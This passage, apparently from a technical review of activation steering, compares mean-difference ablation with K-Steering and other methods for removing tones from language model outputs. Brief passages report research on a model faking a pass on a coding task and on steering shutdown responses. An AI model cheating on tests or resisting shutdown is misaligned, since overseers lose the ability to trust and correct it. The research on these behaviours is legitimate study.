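At (2, −1), zeroing along the gradient gives (0, −1), which has a score of 0. Ablating the fixed direction (1, 1) removes only (0.5, 0.5), because x and y partly cancel, and leaves (1.5, −1.5), which has a score of 1.5. At (−1, −2), there is no cheerfulness to remove, but ablating the fixed direction moves the activation to (0.5, −0.5) and slightly raises the score. The gradient there is zero, so v·v is also zero and the software needs a rule to skip the edit.

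Mean-difference ablation would choose this fixed direction if half the cheerful texts were at (2, −1), half were at (−1, 2), and all the plain texts were at (−1, −1). The cheerful average would be (0.5, 0.5), so the difference would be (1.5, 1.5). Ablating it would move the cheerful texts to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) and the plain texts to (0, 0). Both averages would then be (0, 0), so the activations would be linearly guarded, but the nonlinear score would still separate cheerful from plain perfectly. Gradient-based projection can help most in cases like this. If a model stored cheerfulness in one compact group of activations, the gradient might barely vary, and recomputing it would gain little.

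The full classifier works in the same way with more units. Its gradient is

v = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂w

where w averages the rows of W₃ that belong to the unwanted tones, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit that is switched on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Only D₁ and D₂ depend on the activation. The space of activations therefore splits into regions, each with its own pattern of active units and its own fixed v. The direction changes only when an activation crosses from one region into another.

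### When the edit makes the score worse

Inside one region, the score is a linear function, v·a + c, where c is a constant. If the reflected activation stays in the same region, its score is

v·a' + c = v·a − 2(a·v) + c

so the score changes by −2(a·v). It falls if a·v is positive, but rises if a·v is negative.

For example, if the cheerfulness score is x + 2, its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. An activation at (−1, 0) has a score of 1. Reflection moves it to (1, 0), which triples the score to 3, even though the edit was meant to reduce cheerfulness. Zeroing the component instead moves the activation to (0, 0), which still raises the score, to 2.

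The edit raises the score whenever the starting score is below c, the value the linear formula gives at zero. This is the earlier problem that zero need not be neutral. The classifier learns constants b₁, b₂ and b₃, so there is no reason for c to match the score of plain text. The projection-removal algorithm has no check on the sign of a·v. One simple repair would be to skip the edit when a·v is negative. Another would be to choose a target score t and use

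a' = a − ((v·a + c − t)/(v·v)) v

which gives a score of exactly t if the activation stays in the region. With t = 0, the activation (−1, 0) moves to (−2, 0), where x + 2 is 0. This edit doesn't preserve length, and someone has to decide which score counts as neutral.

Reflection can also fail by moving the activation into another region. If the score is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the activation (2, 0) has a score of 2. The linear formula predicts that reflection will lower the score by 4, but reflection moves the activation to (−2, 0), where the other unit is active and the score is still 2. Zeroing would have lowered the score to 0.

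Reflecting at several layers can create the sign problem even if it was absent at first. Suppose the component along v is 3 and reflection makes it −3. If the next layer adds 0.5 and the gradient still points the same way, the second edit receives −2.5 and reflects it back to 2.5. Zeroing avoids this because the second edit would only remove the 0.5 that the layer added. Oozeer and colleagues ran their projection-removal test at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, whose documentation for the released software, *K-Steering How It Works*, gives an example that trains a classifier at layer 1 and steers at layers 1 and 3. At layer 3, the classifier therefore receives activations from a layer it wasn't trained on.

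### One token or the whole sequence

The formula can act on each token separately or treat the activations of a whole sequence as one long vector. The results can be very different. Suppose two tokens have the same gradient, of length one, and components of 4 and −2 along it:

| | First token's component | Second token's component |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 4 | −2 |
| Reflecting each token separately | −4 | 2 |
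| Reflecting the whole sequence at once | 2 | −4 |

In the whole-sequence version, the two dot products add up to 2, and so do the two squared gradient lengths. The fraction in the formula is 1, so each token loses 2 units. This still preserves the length of the long vector, but not the length of either token's activation.

Oozeer and colleagues define the general version of K-Steering on a whole sequence, averaging the scores over all positions, reasoning that tone belongs to a text rather than to single tokens. They don't specify whether projection removal also uses this average. Marks's blog post describes an update "for each token", but it covers gradient steps, not projection removal. Martian's software lets users choose the layers, but its documentation doesn't specify how the edit combines tokens. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check this in the code, including whether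 the calculation also pools unrelated prompts that the software processes together. If it does, one user's text could affect the edit to another's.

The distinction matters mostly for the prompt. Language model software usually processes the whole prompt at once and then generates the reply one token at a time, so if it edits only the newest activation, both versions do the same thing during the reply. But later tokens attend to the prompt, so editing the prompt's activations differently can change the tone of the answer.

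### Directions learned through the model

Gradient-based projection differs from methods that use gradients to learn a single fixed direction. In such a method, the direction starts as a guess. The software ablates it, measures the effect on the model's output, and repeatedly adjusts the direction to improve that effect. The gradients pass through the language model itself, but only during training. Afterwards, the direction is the same for every activation.

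Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *From Directions to Cones* to find directions that control whether a model accepts simple factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The model could answer only "Yes" or "No". Training minimised a loss with three parts:

L = λ₁L_add + λ₂L_ablate + λ₃L_retain

The first part of the loss is low when adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and L_ablate is low when ablating it makes the model answer "No" to true ones. L_retain measures how much ablation changes the model's output over 30 tokens of its answers to ordinary instructions. The λ's weight the parts. Mean-difference ablation has no equivalent of L_retain, because it computes the direction without using the model's output.

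A single direction flipped between 98.6% and 100% of the answers to true statements in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues then searched for cones, each made up of several perpendicular directions and all their mixtures with no negative weights. Every mixture in a cone should control the behaviour. In Qwen 2.5 7B, random mixtures from a five-dimensional cone still flipped every answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27.1% with five.

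These directions weren't close to the mean difference. In Gemma 2 9B, the first direction of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with it. The others had similarities of around a billionth, far below the 0.017 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space that large, so the procedure probably forced them to be perpendicular to the mean difference. Random mixtures that included them still changed the answers, so the mean difference isn't the only direction that can control a behaviour.

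It is less clear what the directions represent. A direction for saying "yes" would satisfy both L_add and L_ablate, because adding it produces more "Yes" answers and removing it produces more "No" answers, so satisfying both losses doesn't show that a direction represents truth. Similarly, if the loss for a tone direction rewarded a low probability of exclamation marks, ablation might remove the punctuation and leave the enthusiasm. Tone also has no one-word answer to optimise, so the loss would need to score whole replies. When Yu and colleagues tried their method on the sentiment of film reviews, they found no meaningful cone. This may be more because a yes-or-no method suits sentiment poorly than because of how models store sentiment.

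*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector trained on one example can change behaviour across many inputs. Averaging the gradients of the model's own output at a few activations gives a direction with even less computation. Davaripour (2026) did this for a choice between two answers, using 24 training scenarios, in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. Adding the resulting direction changed the answer in only 2 of 96 relevant test scenarios, and in each case only when the options appeared in one of the two orders. The procedure used only small steps and kept the original answer unless the edited one passed several checks, so the result may understate what the direction could do.

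### Computing cost

Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers in each activation. For one token at one layer, mean-difference ablation needs about 6,100 multiplications, half to find the component and half to subtract it. A pass through K-Steering's classifier with six tones needs

3,072 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 = 853,504

multiplications, and the backward pass that computes the gradient needs about as many again. The total is about 1.7 million, or roughly 280 times the cost of mean-difference ablation. Oozeer and colleagues likewise estimate that gradient steps cost several orders of magnitude more than adding a fixed vector. The general version of K-Steering can take several steps, each with its own gradient, so ten steps cost ten times as much. Projection removal needs only one.

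But this is a small amount of computation compared with running the language model. A model with 3 billion parameters does roughly 3 billion multiplications for each token, so removing the projection at all 28 layers would add less than 2%. The delay may be longer than that figure suggests, because the computer has to finish each small calculation before the next layer can start.

| | Work before use | Multiplications per token and layer | Can go into the weights? |
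|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference ablation | Run the model once per training text | About 6,100 | Yes |
| Ablation of a learned direction | Run the model forward and backward many times | About 6,100 | Yes |
| Gradient-based projection | Run the model once per training text, then train the small classifier | About 1.7 million | No |

Gradient-based projection can't be built into the weights because a weight matrix applies the same linear operation to every token. A linear operation M must satisfy M(a + b) = Ma + Mb. In the example with the score max(0, x) + max(0, y), zeroing along the gradient turns (2, −1) into (0, −1) and (−1, 2) into (−1, 0). These results add up to (−1, −1), so a matrix that produced both would have to turn the sum of the original activations, (1, 1), into (−1, −1). Gradient-based projection turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) instead.

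Even if the edit were linear within a region, a second obstacle would remain. The region depends on the full activation, but an output matrix in one layer produces only its own contribution to the residual stream. Someone could add the classifier to the model as an extra component, but the model would then need custom software to run. A fixed direction, whether from a mean difference or from training, avoids both problems.

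### Does moving the classifier's score change the model?

The gradient shows which change to an activation would most affect the classifier. As with a fixed direction, the language model may rely on other information, so the cheerfulness score could drop sharply while the model keeps writing cheerfully.

There is evidence that good classifiers can give poor directions for ablation. In its tests on refusal, *Centered Ablation* tried a direction from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. Of the directions tested, this one separated the groups best but was the least effective to ablate. The experiment edited only the last layer and used a fixed direction, so it doesn't directly test K-Steering.

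Suppose, for example, that cheerful and plain texts differ on average by 10 in one number, which has a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and by 0.1 in another, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. The smaller difference separates the groups more reliably because it is ten standard deviations wide instead of one. If the two numbers are uncorrelated within each group, discriminant analysis weights each by its difference divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.1 and 1,000. The resulting direction points almost entirely along the second number. Ablating it removes the difference of 0.1 and leaves the difference of 10 nearly intact, which is a problem if later layers rely on the larger difference.

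Training can also lead a neural classifier to give small, reliable signals a large weight, and its gradient will then point toward them. LEACE doesn't have this problem because it still moves activations along the difference between the averages. But projection removal uses the gradient both to measure the component and as the direction in which it moves activations.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. The model had repeatedly failed a coding task and could fake a pass. A linear classifier could predict from activations in its replies whether it cheated, but subtracting the classifier's direction from every token had little effect. In five of six comparisons, the cheating rate moved by no more than 10 percentage points according to both AI judges. By contrast, adding or subtracting a vector for calm and confidence produced cheating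 rates between 4% and 44%, compared with 26% for the unedited model.

The post concludes that adding a direction works better than suppressing one. But it didn't test suppression of the emotion directions, so the difference could come from the directions rather than the type of edit. The evidence is also weak. The experiment used one small model and 30 to 50 replies per condition, which is too few to rule out a change of about 20 points in any single comparison. The page also carries an automated rejection notice from LessWrong.

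Other classifiers in the post, which read activations before the reply began, predicted cheating well under the conditions they had been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, but did little better than chance on a condition left out of training. They had apparently learned to recognise the experimental setup. K-Steering's classifier could likewise learn to recognise the system prompt that asked for a tone, because every training example includes one. One could test this by training it on one wording of each prompt and checking whether it still works on replies to another wording, or on naturally cheerful replies with no prompt.

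K-Steering's own results suggest that part of its effect on activations fades before reaching the output. In Marks's blog post, a separate classifier read the activations of Llama 3.2 3B right after the edit, at the same layer. For the eight pairs of tones listed, K-Steering raised the average score for the wanted tones by about 0.86, and additive steering raised it by about 0.22. In the paper, Oozeer and colleagues ran this test at the final layer, after the rest of the model had processed the edit. For pairs of tones in the same model, the average gain was 0.17 with K-Steering and 0.12 with additive steering. The two tests used different questions and settings, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, K-Steering's advantage shrank from almost four times to less than one and a half times, as one would expect if some of the edit had affected only the classifier.

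The edit does have some effect on the text. When GPT-4o mini judged the replies, projection removal did better than mean-difference ablation on six of ten debate styles, but on none of the six tones. The objection therefore doesn't rule the method out, but it does make a drop in the classifier's score poor evidence of success. A convincing test would use judges who see only the text. Its control should be a random edit that moves each activation as far as the classifier's edit does. The usual control, an edit along a random direction, would be too weak because an activation has 3,072 numbers, and its component along a random direction is typically only about 2% of its length.

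## Which method removes a tone or style more effectively?

In the most direct comparison, the K-Steering experiments, Oozeer and colleagues removed six tones and ten styles of argument from the replies of Llama 3.2 3B. Mean-difference ablation did better on the tones, while gradient-based projection did better on most of the argument styles. Averaged over all 16 traits, both methods scored 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1.

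### The questions and the score

The tone questions come from ToneBank and the argument questions from DebateMix. GPT-4o mini wrote both sets. ToneBank's questions fall into 18 categories, including parenting, personal finance and how-to guides. DebateMix covers 19 subjects, such as economics, ethics and religious freedom.

Oozeer and colleagues define the expert tone as formal, authoritative and technical, the empathetic tone as warm and supportive, the cautious tone as hedged and aware of several perspectives, and the concise tone as avoiding elaboration. They also score the removal of "helpful", which they leave out of their list of definitions.

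The ToneBank scores are a better guide to tone than the debate-style scores. Analogy construction means explaining a point by comparing it with something familiar, and empirical grounding means citing data and studies, so removing either debate style changes what an argument contains as well as how it sounds.

GPT-4o mini was also the judge. For each question it read a description of the unwanted trait, the model's unedited reply and the edited reply. It decided whether the edit had succeeded, rated the strength of the change from 0 to 5, and checked that the edited text was coherent. An incoherent reply counted as a failure with a strength of 0. The score for a batch of replies is

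score = (mean strength / 5) × success rate

A failed edit usually lowers both the mean strength and the success rate, which are multiplied to give the score. If 80 of 100 edits succeed with a strength of 4 and the other 20 get 0, the mean strength is 3.2 and the score is 3.2/5 × 0.8 = 0.512. A score of about 0.5 can therefore mean that four out of five edits worked.

### The scores for all 16 traits

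The paper labels its baseline "CAA", which normally stands for contrastive activation addition, a method that steers a model by adding the difference between two average activations. In this experiment, however, the baseline is directional ablation along the mean difference, following Arditi and colleagues. In its other experiments, the paper uses "CAA" for actual addition.

| Trait removed | Mean-difference ablation | Gradient-based projection | Gradient minus mean difference |
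|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate styles** | | | |
| Analogy construction | 0.451 | 0.551 | +0.100 |
| Burden of proof shift | 0.413 | 0.684 | +0.271 |
| Circular anticipation | 0.468 | 0.504 | +0.036 |
| Concession and pivot | 0.486 | 0.338 | −0.148 |
| Empirical grounding | 0.570 | 0.690 | +0.120 |
| Moral framing | 0.620 | 0.570 | −0.050 |
| Appeal to precedent | 0.630 | 0.513 | −0.117 |
| Reductio ad absurdum | 0.432 | 0.627 | +0.195 |
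| Refutation by distinction | 0.567 | 0.700 | +0.133 |
| Straw man reframing | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.154 |
| *Average* | 0.489 | 0.528 | +0.039 |
| **Tones** | | | |
| Casual | 0.800 | 0.770 | −0.030 |
| Cautious | 0.790 | 0.750 | −0.040 |
| Concise | 0.690 | 0.670 | −0.020 |
| Empathetic | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0 |
| Expert | 0.703 | 0.428 | −0.275 |
| Helpful | 0.740 | 0.720 | −0.020 |
| *Average* | 0.752 | 0.688 | −0.064 |

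The gradient method won on six of the ten debate styles, but if both methods were equally likely to win on each style, it would still win on six or more 38% of the time. The differences also vary so much between styles that the average advantage of 0.039 is smaller than its standard error, about 0.047. These scores are weak evidence that the gradient method would win on a new debate style.

Mean-difference ablation did better on five tones and tied on the sixth, so it was the more consistent method. But the expert tone accounts for most of the difference between the two methods' averages, which are 0.762 and 0.740 without it.

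Oozeer and colleagues report no sample size, repeated runs or error bars for these scores, so it is hard to know whether the smaller gaps are real. If each successful edit has a strength of 4 and each failure gets 0, then 97 successes in 100 replies give a score of 0.753, and 95 give 0.722. Two replies would therefore change the score by 0.03, which is as large as the gap on the casual tone. Under the same assumptions, each method would need about 600 replies before a gap of 0.03 was twice its standard error. The gaps of 0.27 on the expert tone and the burden of proof shift are much harder to attribute to chance, unless the samples were very small.

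### How much of the score comes from removing the tone?

The score of 0.79 for removing empathy would be hard to interpret even if it were reliable, because the experiment had no control that ablated a random direction. The judge compared two versions of a reply and was told which trait the edit was meant to remove. If it tended to count any noticeable rewording as a success, ablating a random direction would also score well.

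The paper's third method, deep causal transcoding, gives some reason for concern because it scored quite high on most tones without being designed around tone. It finds vectors that strongly affect later layers, without using examples of any tone. Oozeer and colleagues then assigned one of these vectors to each trait according to its effect on a classifier. The method scored between 0.458 and 0.620 on every tone except casual, where it scored 0.175. Because the vectors weren't random, these scores don't show what a random edit would achieve.

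*Detection != Reliable Control* did include random controls. Besides the response-token direction, it ablated a direction for recognising empathy at every layer and token. Compared with five random-direction ablations, this changed the judge's score for cognitive empathy by 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.03 in Qwen 2.5 7B and −0.53 in Gemma 2 9B, the only large effect. These results show that the ToneBank score could be too high, but they don't prove that it is, because the ToneBank test used different models, questions and scoring.

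It is also unclear whether the unedited replies had the tone before it was removed. Oozeer and colleagues don't specify whether they asked the model for a casual reply before removing casualness. If they used the neutral questions alone, many replies may have had little casualness to remove. That could also explain the low straw man scores, because the model may rarely misrepresent an opponent's argument unless asked to. A fairer test would be to ask the model for the tone, confirm that it appears, and then remove it.

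### Separating the direction from the operation

The two methods used different directions, and mean-difference ablation zeroed the component along its direction while the gradient method reflected it. Either difference could explain a better score.

Suppose switching from the mean difference to the gradient changes a score by D, and switching from zeroing to reflection changes it by O. If the two effects add up, the experiment measured only D + O. For the burden of proof shift, D + O = 0.271. The gradient could account for all of that (D = 0.271, O = 0), or it could have made the result worse (D = −0.1, O = 0.371).

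Reflection is a much larger edit than zeroing. Take the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, and let r = (1, 0). Zeroing gives (0, 4), and reflection gives (−3, 4):

| Edit | Result | Distance moved | New length | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 37° |
| Reflection | (−3, 4) | 6 | 5 | 74° |

Reflection moves the activation twice as far as projection does and turns it through twice the angle. That larger change alone might remove more of a tone, regardless of where the direction r comes from.

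An experiment with four conditions would separate the two effects:

| | Zero the component | Reflect the component |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | Tested | Not tested |
| Gradient direction | Not tested | Tested |

The difference between the rows would show the effect of the direction, and the difference between the columns would show the effect of the operation. If the gradient helped only when combined with reflection, the gap between the rows would be larger in the right-hand column. All four conditions should use the same questions, layers and tokens. Oozeer and colleagues ran their experiment at layer 14 but don't specify whether their baseline also edited the other layers, as is standard.

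The missing conditions would be easy to run. Zeroing along the gradient only requires changing the 2 in the reflection formula to 1, and reflecting along the mean difference only requires changing the 1 in the projection formula to 2. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) already reflects activations without computing a gradient for each one. It uses one dividing plane per layer, reflects activations on the unwanted side, and then adjusts their angle.

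An experiment could also test zeroing the component and then rescaling the activation to its original length. In the example, this gives (0, 5), which keeps the length without reversing the component. If this worked as well as reflection, reflection's advantage would probably come from preserving the length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) similarly compares six steering operations, separating the effects of changing an activation's angle from those of preserving its length.

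Each condition also needs a random control that changes the activations by a comparable amount. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measures this amount as the squared size of the change to each activation relative to the squared size of the activation itself. It weakens the emotion ablation until this ratio matches that of a random ablation, then counts only the extra loss of accuracy as an effect of removing emotion. The paper notes that matching the size doesn't match the downstream effects, but it does prevent a method from seeming more effective only because its edit is larger. The paper measures classification accuracy, so a test of tone would need to use ratings of the generated text instead.

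### Comparisons in which both methods add

In one experiment, Oozeer and colleagues compared two methods with more similar operations, since both added a scaled vector. They steered Llama 3.2 3B toward one debate style and away from another at every layer, using either classifier gradients or mean differences, and tuned the strength of each. The judge used the same scoring formula as before.

| Styles steered between | Gradient | Mean difference |
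|---|---|---|
| Burden and reductio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Burden and straw man | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Empirical and reductio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precedent and burden | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Reductio and analogy | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reductio and concession | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Each method did better on two of the six pairs, and they tied on the other two. The gradient averaged 0.753 and the mean difference averaged 0.778. Six pairs is a small sample, and inducing one style while suppressing another isn't the same as removing a style. Still, the gradient's lead on debate styles disappeared when both methods used addition, as one would expect if reflection had contributed to that lead.

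The gradient has a much larger advantage in other results from the paper, but these were measured with a classifier applied to final-layer activations. When Llama 3.2 3B was steered toward single debate styles, the gradient raised the classifier's score by an average of 0.56, compared with 0.02 for additive steering with the mean difference. Oozeer and colleagues then took the style with the largest gap between the two methods' classifier scores and used GPT-4o mini to rate how strongly that style appeared in the text. The gradient scored 0.37 and the mean difference 0.38. They repeated this check for 15 combinations of model, dataset and number of traits, each time choosing the case with the largest gap in classifier scores. The gradient had the higher classifier score in all 15 cases and the higher GPT-4o mini rating in ten.

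In a later comparison on ToneBank, adding the mean difference scored higher than K-Steering. *ORBIT* (2026) compares both with a new method that steers by rotating activations. In three comparisons on single tones, adding the mean difference scored 95%, 97% and 93%, while K-Steering scored 67%, 53% and 62%. ORBIT's method scored between 97% and 100%.

K-Steering may have been at a disadvantage in that comparison. Its classifier had hidden layers of 128 units and was trained for five passes through the data, compared with 256 units and 30 passes in the original experiments. Both baselines also had adjustable strengths, so the comparison tested K-Steering's general version, not projection removal. The result doesn't settle which method removes a tone better, but it shows that K-Steering's advantage over mean differences can disappear when another team tests it.

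### An earlier success for a learned direction

An older experiment on sentiment found a much larger advantage for a direction learned by gradient descent. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of short film reviews with opposite sentiment and swapped their components along a direction. If h is an activation from one review and k is the matching activation from the other, the edit is

h' = h + (k·r − h·r)r

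For example, if h has a component of 3 along r and k has a component of −2, the edited activation has a component of −2. The part of h at right angles to r stays the same. If r carries the sentiment that the model uses, the swap should change the model's prediction from positive to negative.

They tested this on 460 pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia-1.4B. Every direction came from a small set of artificial reviews, so the test also measured how well the directions carried over to real ones. The table gives the best result for each method at any layer:

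| How they found the direction | Predictions flipped, artificial reviews | Predictions flipped, Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the model's output | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The learned direction flipped three times as many Treebank predictions as the mean difference did. Learning more than one dimension flipped fewer predictions, 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three, perhaps because the larger subspaces fitted the artificial reviews too closely.

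The logistic regression result suggests that this is not early support for gradient-based projection. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so the gradient of its score points along its weights at every activation. Using this direction flipped about as many Treebank predictions as using the mean difference. The successful direction, by contrast, was trained to change the language model's own answer.

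The swap also favored the learned direction in a way that ablation might not. Tigges and colleagues had trained that direction specifically for swapping, which inserts a component from a real review of the opposite sentiment. Ablation sets the component to zero, which may not correspond to any natural text. The experiment shows that the choice of direction can matter a lot for sentiment, but not that the same direction would be three times as good at removing a tone.

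### Does adapting to the input help without gradients?

Gradient-based projection might help because it adapts the direction to each activation. If so, gradients may be unnecessary, because Abdullaev and colleagues' method, CHaRS, adapts the direction using only averages.

CHaRS separately clusters the activations with the trait and those without it. It then matches clusters across the two sets, favoring nearby ones. A cluster can match several others, and each match has its own weight. The difference between the averages of two matched clusters gives a local direction. For a new activation, CHaRS blends the local directions, giving the most weight to those whose starting cluster is closest.

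Abdullaev and colleagues mainly add the blended vector, but they also describe an ablation version. If u(h) is the blended vector at activation h, scaled to length one, the edit is

h' = h − (h·u(h))u(h)

In the earlier example of excitement and warmth, the cheerful texts were at (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the plain texts were at (−1, −1), and the score was max(0, x) + max(0, y). CHaRS can replace the gradient there. The local direction from the first cheerful cluster to the plain one is (−3, 0), which involves only excitement, and the one from the second is (0, −3), which involves only warmth. Zeroing the component of (2, −1) along different directions gives these results:

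| Direction | Edited activation | Cheerfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean difference | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 |
| Blend with 75% weight on the nearer cluster | (0.5, −1.5) | 0.5 |
| Nearer cluster only | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Classifier gradient | (0, −1) | 0 |

When all the weight is on the nearer cluster, CHaRS makes exactly the same edit as the gradient. As the weights even out, it acts more like ordinary mean-difference ablation. CHaRS also needs less computation, at about 70,000 multiplications per token and layer with ten clusters in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 1.7 million for K-Steering's classifier.

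The test closest to tone was on toxic language. Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Linear-AcT learns a single linear map, plus a constant, from toxic activations to neutral ones. According to an AI judge, the share of toxic continuations from Llama 3 8B fell from 14.6% without steering to 7.7% with Linear-AcT and 4.8% with CHaRS. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the shares were 10.3%, 6.1% and 5.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the share was 4.6% with Linear-AcT and 3.6% with CHaRS, but this 1-point gap was smaller than the 1.6-point uncertainty in the CHaRS result.

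These results suggest that a map that varies between clusters can do better than one that applies the same formula everywhere. But CHaRS made Llama 3 8B slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger edit. The experiment compared different kinds of transport map and didn't include mean-difference ablation. Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with mean-difference ablation on refusal, which may be organised differently from tone.

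In another test, 44 people chose whether CHaRS or Linear-AcT made an image generator match a style better. They picked CHaRS 79% of the time for a sketch style but only 54% of the time for a cyberpunk style, so the benefit of adapting depended heavily on the style.

Adapting the strength while keeping the direction fixed has also had mixed results. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) calculates the strength from each activation:

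h' = h + (c·h + b)d

Here d is a fixed steering vector, while training sets the vector c and the constant b. Directional ablation is the special case with d = r, c = −r and b = 0. It therefore also adapts its strength to the input, but it uses a fixed rule where this method learns one.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compares learned strengths with fixed ones in nine models. These tests induced styles rather than removing them, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

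| Style | Fixed strength | Learned strength | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 61.5 | 75.8 | 83.9 |
| Serious | 96.5 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| Informal | 48.1 | 15.4 | 41.5 |
| Formal | 98.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

A learned strength, which adapts the edit to the input, helped remove humour, made little difference for serious and formal writing, and did much worse at removing informality.

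Adding a third row to the four-condition experiment, for the cluster-wise directions of CHaRS, would test whether the gradients themselves matter. If zeroing along cluster-wise directions removed a tone as well as zeroing along gradients, adapting the direction to the input would be enough and the classifier would be unnecessary. If the gradients still did better, the classifier would probably be capturing something that the cluster averages miss. All three rows should use the same training texts, and there should be enough of them to divide into clusters. With 120 stories and ten clusters, each local average would rest on only 12 stories. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) warns of a similar problem in its own comparison, where a nonlinear method designed for 1,500 to 2,000 examples had only 256.

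## Why can removing one direction damage ordinary text?

Ablation also zeroes the component along r in text that was never cheerful. If that component is normally large, a value of zero may never have occurred in training, and the writing can get worse.

### Activations cluster away from zero

A model's activations share a large average instead of scattering evenly around zero, so activations from two unrelated sentences often point in broadly similar directions. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose) gives another reason to doubt that zero is neutral, which is that most behaviours are typically present in a model to some degree.

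Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average activation is (0, 10) for ordinary text and (3, 14) for cheerful text. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

| | Component along r | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (0, 10) | 8 | (−4.8, 3.6) |
| Cheerful average (3, 14) | 13 | (−4.8, 3.6) |

The two averages are only 5 units apart, but ablation moves the average for ordinary text by 8 units and rotates it by 53°. The edit satisfies linear guardedness because it makes the averages identical, but the new shared average is far from both originals.

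Overlap, the absolute cosine between r and the average direction of ordinary activations, measures this risk. Here it is 8/10 = 0.8. In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the plain average (1, −1, 2) had a component of −0.2 along r and a length of 2.45, so the overlap was 0.08 and ablation barely changed the average.

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo measured overlap after the last layer of eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their tests used a refusal direction, but the results below cover only answers to ordinary requests and fluency. Across the models, the overlap ranged from 0.02, about the same as for a random direction, to 0.47. It also varied by trait. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it was 0.13 for the main direction and 0.33 for a happiness direction.

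The shared average points in a different direction from the one in which activations vary most. In the three models that Dang and Ngo examined, the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.11 to 0.22. The direction of greatest variation was much closer to the mean-difference direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.99, so deleting it to "clean up" the activations would have deleted the trait itself.

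### Ablation after the last layer

Dang and Ngo chose the last layer because they could calculate exactly what ablation does there. After that layer, a transformer rescales the activation h to a standard size, multiplies each number by a fixed gain, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. With G for the gains, W for the unembedding matrix and d for the number of entries in h, the scores are

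scores = √d · WGh / |h|

Ablation replaces h with h − (h·r)r. Because W and G are linear, this subtracts (h·r)WGr from WGh. Dividing by |h| turns h·r into the cosine of the angle between h and r, which gives

new scores = τ × (old scores − √d · cos(h, r) · f)

The vector f = WGr is the direction's footprint, with one entry for each token. τ is the old length of h divided by its new length. It multiplies all the scores equally, so it can't change which token scores highest.

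Ablation at this point is therefore a fixed bias on the vocabulary. The footprint determines which tokens rise and fall, and the cosine determines how far. For a happiness direction, the tokens that fall most include "joyful" and "delighted". Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and write g for √d · cos(h, r):

| Token | Footprint | Score before | Score with g = 1 | Score with g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
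| the | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| pleased | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| delighted | 2 | 1 | −1 | −11 |
| Here | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

With g = 1, "the" still scores highest and the text doesn't change. With g = 6, "Here" scores highest, although it originally had the lowest score of the four. The footprint is the same at the next token, so "Here" may well score highest again. In a model with 3,072 numbers per activation, √d is about 55, so a cosine of 0.11 is enough to make g = 6.

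Dang and Ngo tested the formula by using it to predict the first token of each edited reply from the unedited activation. The prediction matched the edited model's actual first token on 96.1% of prompts overall. The match rate was between 96.3% and 99.9% in seven of the eight models, but only 82.1% in Gemma 2 9B. They link this lower rate to how Gemma's replies continue after the first token, which doesn't obviously explain a mismatch in the first token.

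The exact result holds only for edits made after the last layer, which affect the next token only through the rescaling and the unembedding matrix. An edit at layer 14 also passes through the attention and MLP steps of every later layer. These can amplify, cancel or transform it, and no simple formula describes the outcome. The result also assumes that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. If it samples instead, τ affects the choice of token. Ablation usually shortens the activation, which puts τ above 1 and makes likely tokens even more likely.

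This limits what the analysis can prove about the usual procedure, which removes a direction at every layer. A direction can overlap the shared average at earlier layers too, so the geometric problem still exists there. But a low overlap after the last layer doesn't guarantee a low overlap at layer 14.

### What overlap predicts

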